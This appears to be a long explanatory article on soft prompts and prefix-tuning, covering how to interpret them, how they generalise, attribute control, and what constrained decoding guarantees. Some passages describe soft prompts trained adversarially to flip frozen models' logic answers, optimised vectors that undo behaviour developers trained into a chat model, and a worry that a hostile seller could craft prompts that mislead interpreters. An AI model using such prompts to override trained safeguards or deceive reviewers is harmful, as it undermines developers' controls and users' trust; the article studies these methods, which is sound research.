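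Most of the drop to 32% reflects the gap between a soft prompt and any short written description, and only a small part comes from mistakes in translation. On the training tasks, the original instructions scored only 0.236, so even a perfect translation into those instructions would have kept about a third of the performance. The translations also worked at least as well on GPT-4o mini, a model the translator had not been used with, so unlike the trained image embeddings, they transferred to another model.

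A soft prompt can perform badly even when its translation describes the task correctly. One soft prompt for sorting texts into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was right 41% of the time, though the classification translator named all five labels correctly. The team suggests that the prompt contains the right task but the model fails to carry it out.

A fluent translation can also be wrong. The general translator described a prompt for grading film reviews as one that sorts messages into invitations, calls to retweet and information.

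A deeper problem is that the translator was trained only to state what each task was. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it did not learn to describe how a prompt solves the task. The shop already knows that its prompt labels reviews. It wants to know whether the prompt treats "fine" as a complaint, and no training example contained that kind of fact. Given the biased résumé prompt, such a translator would probably describe an ordinary ranking task.

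None of the studies that use a language model to interpret learned prompts included a prompt trained to mislead the interpreter. Khashabi and colleagues tested nearest-word reading this way, and the method failed. Until someone does the same for model-written descriptions, they are hypotheses to check, and a hostile seller might be able to make them misleading.

### Reading the output instead of the vectors

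Zhang and colleagues also looked for what their GPT-OSS mathematics prompt had learned by comparing predictions. On 100 new problems, they had the frozen model, its further-trained copy (the teacher) and the frozen model with the soft prompt write solutions. They then ran each model over the same texts and compared its probabilities for every next token with the teacher's. Their measure was the KL divergence D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. For a model A and the unprompted model S, the share of the gap to the teacher T that A closes is

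$$G = 100\left(1 - \frac{D(T\,\|\,A)}{D(T\,\|\,S)}\right)$$

The soft prompt cut the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. It raised the probability of "But", "Check" and question marks, and lowered that of "So" and "Thus". The unprompted model tended to state a result and move on, while the prompted model questioned the result before moving on, as the teacher did.

A written instruction to question and check each intermediate result closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer version closed 1.6%, and an instruction that didn't mention checking closed 1.1%. None of them did meaningfully better than the soft prompt's untrained starting vectors, which closed 2%.

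Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that words can express, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They studied one prompt and tried only three handwritten instructions, whereas Hu and colleagues searched for better ones. Their measure also compares probabilities token by token, so a model that checked its work in a different style would score low.

Their account of the prompt is in words, and it appears accurate. "It makes the model check intermediate results" fairly describes the change, even though the same words fail as an instruction. Hewitt and colleagues substituted a description for the vectors, which tests whether the text can replace the prompt. A description can fail that test and still help a person predict what the model will do.

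Attention measurements suggest why one sentence could not replace the soft prompt. The soft prompt kept 80% of its improvement when only the answer tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input tokens could. The model thus draws on the prompt throughout its answer. Different tokens also take different information from it, since the 80% fell to 28% when the team gave every answer token the same average of that information in one layer.

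The shop could make the same kind of comparison without translating the soft prompt into words, by running the frozen model on its reviews with and without the prompt and listing the reviews whose label probabilities change most. If reviews containing "fine" cluster at the top, the shop has found a rule that it would probably never find from the nearest words. The finding would apply only to the kinds of review on its list.

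## Whether the learned behaviour holds on new inputs

Customers will send the shop reviews unlike the ones it has tested. The shop may want to use its kettle-review prompt on film reviews, which is the same task on a new subject. It may train a prefix to make the model write in a positive tone and expect it to do so on any topic. A prompt may also change the model's answers to questions that were not in the training data. Researchers have tested these three cases separately.

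### The same task on a new subject

The best-known evidence that a frozen model helps on new inputs comes from Li and Liang (2021), who trained GPT-2 to turn encyclopedia facts into sentences. The training facts came from nine categories, such as monuments, and half of the test facts came from five categories that never appeared in training. They compared the prefix with full fine-tuning, fine-tuning of only the top two layers, and adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between frozen ones. The table gives BLEU scores, and the percentages are the share of the model's size that each method trained.

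| Model and method | Seen categories | Unseen categories | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 | 36.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium, top two layers | 53.6 | 18.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium, adapters (3%) | 60.4 | 48.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium, adapters (0.1%) | 54.5 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, prefix (0.1%) | 62.9 | 45.6 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 | 22.2 |
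| GPT-2 Large, prefix | 63.4 | 47.7 | 15.7 |

On the unseen categories, the prefix beat full fine-tuning by 17.9 points on GPT-2 Medium but by only 4.6 on GPT-2 Large, which has a little over twice as many weights. The larger model raised fine-tuning's score by 15.4 points and the prefix's by 2.1. A fully fine-tuned T5, the best published system at the time, scored 52.8 on the same categories, more than any method in the table. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always generalise badly, and the often-quoted gap of 17.9 points is largely due to fine-tuning's weak result on GPT-2 Medium.

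The adapters did about as well as the prefix on the unseen categories, so the gain may come from freezing the pretrained weights and not from anything special about prompts. Li and Liang suggest this too, but leave open why freezing would help. Having few trainable parameters can't be the whole reason, because the larger adapters beat the smaller ones on those categories. Freezing most of the model isn't enough either, because fine-tuning only the top two of the 24 layers gave the worst score.

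Li and Liang found a smaller effect in news summaries. When they trained BART on general news and tested it on sports articles, the prefix scored 31.51 on ROUGE-L and fine-tuning scored 30.26. When they trained on world, UK and business news and tested on subjects such as health and technology, the prefix scored 31.47 and fine-tuning 31.15. Fine-tuning had scored 1.2 points higher when the training and test articles covered the same subjects, so changing the subject put the prefix ahead, but only slightly.

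Lester and colleagues ran a similar test on question answering. They trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on six other datasets without further training. They decided when to stop training using only the SQuAD score, so the other datasets did not influence training. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

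| Dataset | Source of the text | Fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (training task) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical texts | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
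| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

The soft prompt led by 2.0 points on average over the six new datasets, but without TextbookQA it trailed by 0.1 points on average. Its deficit on DROP was about as large as the spread between runs. Lester and colleagues observe that the gains tend to be larger when the new text is further from Wikipedia. TextbookQA and BioASQ fit that pattern, but DuoRC does not, since its film plots are a new subject and the soft prompt did worse on them.

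Lester and colleagues also tested paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two texts have the same meaning. One dataset contains pairs of questions from Quora and the other contains pairs of sentences from the news. After training on the questions, the soft prompt was right on 76.3% of the news pairs and the fine-tuned model on 73.1%. After training on the news pairs, the soft prompt was right on 75.4% of the question pairs and the fine-tuned model on 74.9%, but the fine-tuned model's F1 score was 1.2 points higher.

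Lester and colleagues argue that a soft prompt is less able to memorise misleading words in the training data because it can't change the model's general understanding of language. Some soft prompts for SNLI still relied on such words. Soft prompts can also fail outright even though the model is frozen, as those tested on QNLI did.

For the shop, the drop from familiar to unfamiliar subjects matters more than the difference between methods. The soft prompt fell from 94.8 on SQuAD to an average of 71.7 on the six new datasets, and the fine-tuned model fell from 94.9 to 69.7. Part of the drop is because some of the new datasets are harder. Even so, a score on kettle reviews is a poor estimate of the score on film reviews, and the shop needs some labelled film reviews to measure that score.

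### Sentiment and topic in free text

Attribute control means making a model's continuations of a text have some general property, such as positive sentiment, a given topic or a polite tone. Unlike in labelling, many different outputs can be correct. Researchers usually train one prefix per attribute on texts that have it. To test a prefix, they put it in front of unrelated openings, such as "The potato", and use a classifier to count how many continuations show the attribute.

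Training each prefix separately has a weakness. The loss on positive film reviews falls when the prefix makes the model write positively, but it also falls when the prefix merely makes the model write like a film reviewer. The prefix for negative reviews learns the same style, so both prefixes spend much of their effort on what the two sets share. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, dealt with this by training the prefixes together and adding a second term to the loss. If x is a text with attribute y, and p(x | y) is the probability that the model gives x with the prefix for y in place, the loss is

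$$L = -\,0.8\,\log p(x \mid y)\;-\;0.2\,\log\frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')}$$

where the sum covers all the prefixes. The first term is ordinary prefix-tuning. Suppose a positive review is three times as probable under the positive prefix as under the negative one. The fraction is then 3/4, and its negative logarithm is 0.29. If training makes the review nine times as probable, the fraction is 9/10 and the figure falls to 0.11. Writing like a film reviewer doesn't help here, because it raises both probabilities equally.

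Qian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Medium with prefixes of ten vectors. They trained the sentiment prefixes on film reviews, gave the model 15 short openings and generated 45 continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. The table gives the percentage of continuations that showed the requested attribute, with perplexity under a larger version of GPT-2 in brackets as a measure of fluency. Lower is better for perplexity and for the percentages in the last column. GeDi, a rival method, uses an additional trained model to adjust the probability of every next token.

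| Method | Negative | Positive | One of 4 topics | One of 14 topics | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 43.8 (13.6) | 56.2 (13.6) | 25.0 (14.1) | 7.2 (14.1) | 57.4 (37.2) |
| Written instruction | 71.6 (15.5) | 74.4 (15.4) | 69.7 (15.4) | 46.6 (16.4) | 62.3 (39.0) |
| Ordinary prefix | 65.1 (14.1) | 75.5 (13.7) | 85.5 (24.3) | 56.5 (25.2) | 51.7 (78.7) |
| Contrastive prefix | 79.9 (14.3) | 83.3 (14.0) | 91.6 (22.7) | 90.3 (35.4) | 21.7 (85.3) |
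| GeDi | 96.7 (151.5) | 96.0 (105.6) | 96.4 (119.1) | not tested | 20.5 (166.0) |

The ordinary prefix controlled sentiment no better overall than putting "This is a negative review:" or its positive counterpart in front of the opening. The contrastive prefix did better than both with almost no loss of fluency, but about one continuation in five still had the wrong sentiment. Controlling topic and toxicity reduced fluency more. The contrastive prefix cut toxic continuations from 57.4% to 21.7% but more than doubled the perplexity. GeDi had the highest success rates for sentiment and topic but produced by far the least natural text.

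With only 24 training examples per attribute, the contrastive prefixes still reached 81.5% accuracy across the four topics, but perplexity rose to 56.3. All these results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, a 2023 successor, repeated part of the comparison. On sentiment, the ordinary prefix scored 71.9% and the contrastive prefix 78.7%, close to Qian and colleagues' averages of 70.3% and 81.6%. The paper's own best variant reached 89.0%. On topics, the four prefix methods scored between 84.8% and 86.7%, so the refinements made little difference. GeDi again scored higher than the prefixes on both sentiment and topics, but its perplexity on sentiment was 127, against at most 23 for the prefixes.

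### Who decides whether the control worked

Because a classifier can be wrong and perplexity can miss bad writing, Qian and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations without knowing which method had produced each. For sentiment, people most often chose the contrastive prefix as the best match for the requested attribute, with 34% of the votes against 29% for the written instruction and 21% for GeDi. But for quality of writing, they preferred the written instruction by 38% to 22%. For topics, they preferred the contrastive prefix on quality, with 54% of the votes, although its perplexity was higher than the written instruction's. The team found that the model often repeated itself after the written instruction, which lowers perplexity because repetition is easy to predict. Agreement among the three people who judged each item was moderate at best (0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for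 topic, where 1 is perfect).

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) retested 12 systems under the same conditions, with four sets of openings, three random seeds and an average over three classifiers for each attribute. Among these systems, Prior CTG uses prefixes and DisCup uses soft prompts trained with the help of a classifier.

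| System | Attribute | Original paper | Retest, same openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |

Scores also fell for two of the other systems and rose for two, one of which did better on both attributes. Across the eight comparisons that Lorandi and Belz could make, the original scores correlated only weakly with the new ones (0.31).

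The lower scores may partly reflect classifier errors, so they don't show that 8% of Prior CTG's texts had the wrong sentiment. When Lorandi and Belz ran the three sentiment classifiers on real customer reviews with known labels, the classifiers were right 90.5%, 95.2% and 85.7% of the time. Perfectly controlled texts might therefore score little more than 90%, unless generated texts are easier to classify than real ones. The classifiers also disagree with one another, and GeDi scored 97.6% with one and 81.0% with another. Differences of a few points are therefore too small to separate two systems, and a score from one classifier isn't enough to tell whether a system is nearly perfect.

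Prior CTG and DisCup matched or beat the study's two chat models on sentiment, and Prior CTG was far ahead on topic, scoring 84.3% against 55.6% for Llama 2 70B. Both chat models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well written instructions work today.

### Two attributes at once

The shop might want text that is both positive and about sport. This seems easy with prefixes, because one can put a sentiment prefix and a topic prefix side by side. *LiFi* (2024) notes this convenience in its review of earlier methods, but also says that prefix methods are efficient but control the text weakly.

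The formula for the prefix share gives one reason to expect problems when two separately trained prefixes are combined. Suppose that in a single attention head the input's similarities add up to 10, and so do those of each prefix. Either prefix alone gets half of the weight. When both are used together, each gets a third, and the input's share also falls from a half to a third, so each prefix operates under conditions that didn't occur in its training.

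Qian and colleagues joined separately trained sentiment and topic prefixes and measured the two attributes separately. When they asked for negative text on one of 14 topics, 66.0% of the continuations had the right sentiment and 64.9% the right topic. For positive text, the figures were 81.8% and 71.2%. The topic prefix alone had reached 90.3% topic accuracy. The order of the two prefixes made no difference. Training the prefixes together raised the figures to 81.2% and 76.9% for negative text and 88.9% and 73.1% for positive text, but more than doubled the perplexity.

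Separate percentages overstate success, because a text has to meet both requests. From 66.0% and 64.9%, the share of texts that met both could be anywhere between 31% and 65%. Lorandi and Belz counted only texts with both attributes right:

| System | Sentiment right | Topic right | Average of the two | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 53.9 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
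| Llama 2 70B, written instruction | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.4 |

Earlier papers usually reported the average of the success rates on each attribute. For Prior CTG, these rates were 85.5% and 64.9%, which average 75.2%, but only 53.9% of texts met both requests. That is close to the 55.5% expected if success on one attribute had no bearing on the other. Its texts also became more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 38.8% when it controlled sentiment alone to 17.9% when it controlled both attributes.

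Multi CTG, which also combines prefixes, scored 12.5% on both. Choosing at random among two sentiments and four topics would give the same score, so its texts showed no sign of control. A failure this complete may be due more to how the released code ran in the retest than to the method.

All these texts were short, and a prefix controls the text less as it gets longer, so the figures probably overstate how well a prefix would work over several pages.

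### Control built in during pretraining

Every method so far adds control to an existing model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, instead trained a 3-billion-weight model, Mancelle-3B, with a control channel from the start. During pretraining, the model received the text along with a list, drawn from a vocabulary of 844 features, of those the next stretch of text would or would not have. The text could not alter this list. Because the list helped predict the text, the model learned to rely on it, and a user can later steer the model's output by changing the list.

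The team measured steering with 100 concepts and ten instructions for each. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The team combined the last two scores into a quality score, using the harmonic mean, which is low when either score is low. An answer that scores 2 for fluency and 0.5 for following the instruction gets 0.8, while the ordinary average would be 1.25.

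The team compared Mancelle-3B with Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size that they had fine-tuned on conversations. Mancelle-3B expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did with any of four methods added afterwards, which were a written instruction, LoRA and two methods that add a vector to the model's internal state. One of the vector methods came close, but only at strengths where the quality of the answers had collapsed. Pythia's steering became stronger than Mancelle-3B's when the team trained it further on conversations containing a written steering request and a matching answer.

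Mancelle-3B matched the concept scores that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B reached with a plain written instruction, but its overall quality was lower. Those two models were pretrained on more than twenty times as much text. So building control into a model can produce strong steering, but an ordinary instruction steered a well-trained small model as strongly.

The comparison did not include a trained prefix, so it doesn't show how prefixes rank against the other methods, but it does raise the standard a prefix has to meet. On GPT-2, written instructions were weak, and a contrastive prefix easily beat them. On models from 2024 and 2025, a written instruction is among the strongest methods and needs no training, while LoRA, like a prefix, needs a separate training run for every concept.

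### Judgments on unfamiliar logic puzzles

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (July 2026) tests recent models on syllogisms, such as "All ravens are birds, all birds are animals, therefore all ravens are animals". One task is to judge whether the conclusion must follow from the premises (validity), and the other is to judge whether all three statements can be true together (satisfiability). A program can compute the right answers, so the study needs no classifier or judge.

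Brian Chen trained soft prompts to make a frozen model give wrong answers to puzzles it had solved correctly, for example calling valid arguments invalid. The puzzles have 256 logical forms, each written in four ways: with meaningful words, repeated words, symbols and random strings. Chen used 128 forms for training, 64 for development and 64 for the final test. The table gives the percentage of targeted answers that the soft prompts reversed on forms outside the training set.

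| Model and change of answer | Wording as in training | New wording | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 85.4 | 90.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, valid to invalid | 89.6 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, valid to invalid | 60.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |

Random vectors of the same length and size reversed fewer than 1% of Gemma's answers. On Qwen3.6, Chen also drew 1,000 random prompts and kept the 20 that worked best on the development puzzles, but these still transferred much less strongly than the trained prompts. Short neutral phrases changed a few answers on the development puzzles and none on the test puzzles. These phrases had nothing to do with logic, so the result doesn't rule out other text having the same effect. An instruction to always answer "invalid" might well do so.

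The effect also appeared when the models wrote out an answer instead of choosing between two given answers. The prompts that did best in development reversed at least 97% of the targeted answers from Qwen3.6 and between 67% and 81% of those from Qwen3-8B. Gemma often answered validity questions in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, so the study gives no figure for Gemma on those questions.

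The advantage of trained prompts over random ones is more reliable than the exact figures. Each test covered only six targeted forms, or 24 puzzles. To check whether the choice of forms mattered, Chen repeated the experiment with four different divisions of the forms into training, development and test sets. The trained prompts beat random ones in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 percentage points. But on the task of turning "valid" into "invalid", Gemma's figure was 60.9% in the original division and between 90.6% and 99.0% in the four new ones. Prompts trained under the new divisions reversed all six of the original test forms, so the difference came from which puzzles Chen had used to train and select the prompt, not from unusually hard test forms.

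### What transferred

The trained prompts reversed answers on unseen puzzles, but mostly because they had learned to prefer one answer. With them in place, Qwen3.6 gave the target answer to between 96% and 99% of the puzzles it had originally solved. Only 24 of the 256 puzzle forms are valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would reverse every targeted answer, keep all its correct answers to the invalid puzzles and be right on 91% of the forms overall. Low damage to the other answers is therefore not evidence that a prompt has a precise effect.

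Chen tested the explanation directly by leaving out the soft prompt and adding a fixed bonus to the target answer's score. This reversed 75.0% of the answers in one direction and 78.3% in the other, without damaging the rest. The letters A and B stood for different answers in different puzzles, so the preference was for a meaning rather than a letter.

If a prompt worked only by adding a fixed bonus to the score of one answer, its effect would be predictable. Suppose the model scores "invalid" 3 points below "valid" on one puzzle and 7 points below on another. A bonus of 5 for "invalid" would reverse the first answer and leave the second unchanged. Chen fitted simple formulas of this kind, with separate settings for the targeted puzzles and the others, and used them to predict the new score gaps on test puzzles. The formulas explained 82% to 87% of the variation for Gemma, 55% to 76% for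 Qwen3.6, and 20% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. Within the targeted puzzles alone, they explained almost none of the variation for the Qwen models, although they often predicted which answers would change. Prompts with similar success rates can therefore have quite different effects on individual inputs.

Two more results limit how general the effect is. Prompts trained in the opposite direction, from the common answer to the rare one, reversed far fewer answers, 25% to 40% on Qwen3.6 and 8% to 18% on Gemma. Prompts trained on either validity or satisfiability also did little on the other task, with a highest transfer rate of 12.1% on Qwen3.6.

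A prompt that transfers weakly can still do harm on other tasks. One set of Gemma's validity prompts reversed at most 1.4% of the targeted satisfiability answers but, as a side effect, spoiled 42.1% of the answers that the model should have kept. The Qwen3 prefix for labelling abusive comments had a similar side effect on encyclopedia text. A shop that puts its review prompt in front of other requests could have the same problem, and a test on held-back reviews would not reveal it.

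If nine of the shop's ten training reviews are positive, a prompt that leans towards "positive" will look accurate on any new set with the same mix. The shop could easily mistake this bias for accuracy, an error the syllogism study guards against. It should check the prompt's accuracy on negative reviews separately, using a test set that contains enough of them.

### Changing how a model starts to reason

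A prompt can also influence how a long answer develops without determining its result. Before training the strategy-based soft prompts in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen tested the idea with plain-text prompts on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They put a description of a strategy before or after each problem and had the model attempt the problem several times.

With the descriptions, the model solved a larger share of problems at least once in a small or moderate number of attempts, and a larger share of its attempts were correct on average. The gain in problems solved shrank as the number of attempts grew. Text placed before the problem worked consistently better than text placed after it, and simple number labels rarely helped as much as the descriptions. The descriptions may have made the model more likely to use methods it already had, since with enough attempts it found many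 of the same solutions without them.

One study trained soft prompts by reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems from a collection called MATH, then tested them on 500 MATH problems, school mathematics, two sets of harder problems and a test of following instructions. An extra reward for distinct prompts gave its largest gain, 11.6 percentage points, on the MATH problems, which are closest to the training data, but it lowered some of the other scores.

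## What is guaranteed and what is not

Suppose the shop wants to connect its review labeller to a program that emails an apology to every unhappy customer. It then needs to know how the labeller will behave on reviews that nobody has tested. It could have three kinds of assurance:

- **A guarantee by construction** holds for every input because of how the system works. For example, a program that prints the more probable of two labels can never print a third word.
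- **A statistical bound from testing** limits how often the system fails, such as "on at most 1 review in 1,000, with 95% confidence". It applies only to inputs like those in the test.
- **A good average score** reports how often the system was right on certain examples. If 190 of 200 test reviews get the right label, the score is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

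Most published results on continuous prompts are average scores. Continuous prompts do guarantee some things by construction, but these guarantees cover the model and its other users, not the text the model writes.

### What frozen weights guarantee

Training a continuous prompt changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights as they were. If the shop removes the prompt, the model computes the same probabilities for the same input as before, apart from tiny rounding differences that can occur in any model. The shop doesn't need to test this, though it can compare the weight file with a stored copy to check that nobody has altered it. After full fine-tuning, the shop can restore the original model only if it kept the old weights. LoRA offers the same guarantee as a continuous prompt if its matrices stay separate from the weights.

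The guarantee covers the model the researchers froze. Lester and colleagues froze T5 after extra training on text continuation, so the guarantee doesn't cover the original T5. P-tuning offers no such guarantee when it trains the weights along with the vectors, as in the SuperGLUE experiments.

Removing a prompt also doesn't undo its effect on a conversation in progress, because the answers the model wrote with the prompt stay in its context and influence what it writes next. Any cached keys and values of earlier tokens also carry the prompt's effect, so the server has to recompute them.

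Li and Liang suggest training a separate prefix for each user, using only that user's data. Because the model's weights stay frozen, an operator can add or delete one user's prefix without changing the model's answers to anyone else. Batching requests from several users doesn't mix them, because attention works within each text and not across the batch. Deleting a prefix deletes everything that training learned from that user's data. Removing one user's influence is much harder with a single model fine-tuned on everybody's data, because it is spread over the shared weights.

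This separation depends on how the operator produces the prefixes. If they all start from a prompt pretrained on many users' data, or if a router merges several users' prompts, information can pass between users again. A prefix can also memorise its training data, as the experiment with random part-of-speech labels showed, so an operator should protect a user's prefix as carefully as the data used to train it.

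None of this limits what the model does while a prompt is attached. Optimised vectors can also undo behaviour that developers trained into a model. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) found this in part with a small chat model.

### Why a prompt cannot rule out a word

The frozen model's final step uses softmax to turn a score for each token in the vocabulary into a probability. A continuous prompt can change the scores but not this calculation. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so no prompt can reduce a token's probability to zero. For example, suppose a forbidden token has a probability of 0.1%. Lowering its score by 2.3 while the other scores stay the same reduces its probability to about 0.01%, and each further drop of 2.3 divides it by about ten again.

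Small probabilities add up over a long text. If a forbidden token has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 500 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities and lengths.

| Chance at each step | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
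| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 500 tokens, the probability at each step would have to be below about 1 in 50,000.

Real steps are not independent, because a word that appears once often appears again. At a 0.1% chance per step, a 500-token text contains 0.5 forbidden tokens on average. If forbidden tokens always came in groups of ten, about 5% of texts would contain any, and if no text contained more than one, 50% would. The 39% figure therefore illustrates how small risks accumulate, but it doesn't predict how often a particular prompt will fail.

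The shop could have the program always take the most probable token instead of choosing randomly. A forbidden token with a probability of 0.1% would then never appear. But the same token might be the most probable one on some untested review, and the program would then choose it every time. Training a prompt does not rule out such reviews, because the loss covers only the training examples.

### Output format as a test case

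Output format is a good candidate for a guarantee because a program can check whether an answer is one of the permitted labels. Without extra training on text continuation, the mid-sized T5 models of 2021 gave answers outside the permitted labels on many tasks.

T5's original training replaced stretches of text with markers and had the model fill them in. For "The kettle leaked on the second day", the model might receive "The kettle [marker] second day" and have to write the marker followed by "leaked on the". Every answer began with a marker, so the model never practised writing an answer without one. Lester and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning could easily overcome this habit but a prompt could not, because a prompt doesn't change the weights that produce the output.

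Their results fit this suspicion. Without the extra training, only two of the five sizes worked well, and the smallest model beat the three mid-sized ones. The mid-sized models scored zero, which is less than a model would score by always giving the same permitted label.

The scores varied little over three runs at each size, so bad luck with the seed was not the cause.

Lester and colleagues tried putting a marker at the start of each correct answer, to match what the models had learned, but this hardly helped. Extra training, for a tenth as many steps as the original, made models of every size work reliably.

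Five years later, a different group, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), proposed soft prompts as a way to fix format failures in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*. In these failures, a model knows the answer but scores zero because it writes the answer in the wrong form. This is especially common in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. In a blog post about the work, Erkan describes a base model that correctly works out that a child found 16 seashells, then repeats the question and answers it wrongly, so the scoring program misses the correct answer.

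The proposal is to train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the benchmark's training set, then run the test with those vectors in place. This takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion weights. The team tested seven models on seven datasets and measured format-following accuracy and knowledge accuracy. Format-following accuracy is the share of answers in the expected form, whether or not they are right. Knowledge accuracy is the share of right answers in any form. During the 80 steps, format-following accuracy rose to between 90% and 100% while knowledge accuracy stayed flat.

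The training examples come from the benchmark itself, so a soft prompt could inflate scores by teaching the model new facts or the most common answer. The flat line is good evidence that this did not happen, although on open-ended questions the measurement relies on another language model to judge the answers. Base models' scores with soft prompts also predicted how the finished models would rank more reliably than their scores with written prompts, whether or not the written prompts included worked examples.

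The two sets of results are compatible. Base models today usually learn to continue ordinary text throughout pretraining, which T5 learned to do in its extra training. A soft prompt then only has to bring out a form of answer the model can already produce.

A format-following rate of 90% to 100% is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular output will have the right format. A few malformed answers have little effect on a benchmark score, because the score averages over many questions. But if a shop labels reviews and feeds every label into another program, a 95% rate means 50 unusable labels in every 1,000 reviews.

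### Enforcing the form

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer. Before the model chooses each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The softmax cannot set a probability to exactly zero. The program works from outside the model, with or without a continuous prompt.

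*ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constrained decoding, calls a decoder sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every string that satisfies the constraint. If the constraint allows "negative" and other labels, a decoder that only ever prints "negative" is sound but not complete.

Constrained decoding can prevent errors of form that remain after training. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a test in which each answer had to be written in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, and had to fit a schema, a description of the required fields and the type of value each one takes. A GPT-4o model trained to follow schemas got 93% of the answers in the right form. Adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

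In practice, the guarantee depends on the software that implements it and the conditions attached to it. The output may not fit the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit, and the service accepts only some kinds of schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the equivalent features from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on large, complex schemas and found that they sometimes produced less valid output than a plain written request. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on 115 audio items, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid answers for two Gemini models, to 95.6% and 86.9%, but lowered it for GPT-5.4, from 86.9% to 80.8%.

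### Form without truth

Suppose the model is given a customer's delivery address by mistake and assigns a probability of 0.2% to "negative", 0.1% to "positive" and 99.7% to everything else. A program that allows only the two labels turns these into 67% and 33%, and the shop receives an apparently normal label for something that isn't a review. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a model may invent content when the input has nothing to do with the schema. The shop could add a third permitted label, "not a review", but the constraint can't ensure that the model chooses it when the input isn't a review.

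Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used this kind of constraint with soft prompts that make a frozen model rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5. In one experiment they removed the written instructions, so only the soft prompt conveyed the task, and took the most probable of the five digits as the rating. The constraint guaranteed a valid rating even when all five were improbable. But for Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with human ratings of toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

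A rating can be valid in form and still mean the opposite of what the user wants. Without a soft prompt and with short written instructions, the same Llama model had an agreement of −0.539 on toxicity. When the team reversed its ratings, changing 1 to 5 and 2 to 4, the agreement rose to 0.391. The model had partly reversed the scale, and checking the form of its answers would not have revealed this.

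Larger comparisons also find that models get the format right more often than the content. In the main tests of *The Structured Output Benchmark*, all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In the audio test, enforcing the schema changed value accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested tool calls, in which a model writes a request for a program to run a function. For Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already valid, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 points. This is expected, since blocking invalid tokens makes little difference to a model that wasn't choosing them.

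A constraint can also cover properties other than form, if a program can check them. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) extends the method to guarantee that generated scripts finish and run without errors. But a script can run without errors and still do something its user didn't ask for. Similarly, a program can check that the shop's label is "positive" or "negative", but it can't check that the label is right, which is why the shop needs the model.

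Constraints can also prevent a correct answer. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a strict constraint may block the reasoning a model would have written before answering.

The shop can use a constraint and a continuous prompt together, but how often the label is right remains a question for testing.

### What testing can add

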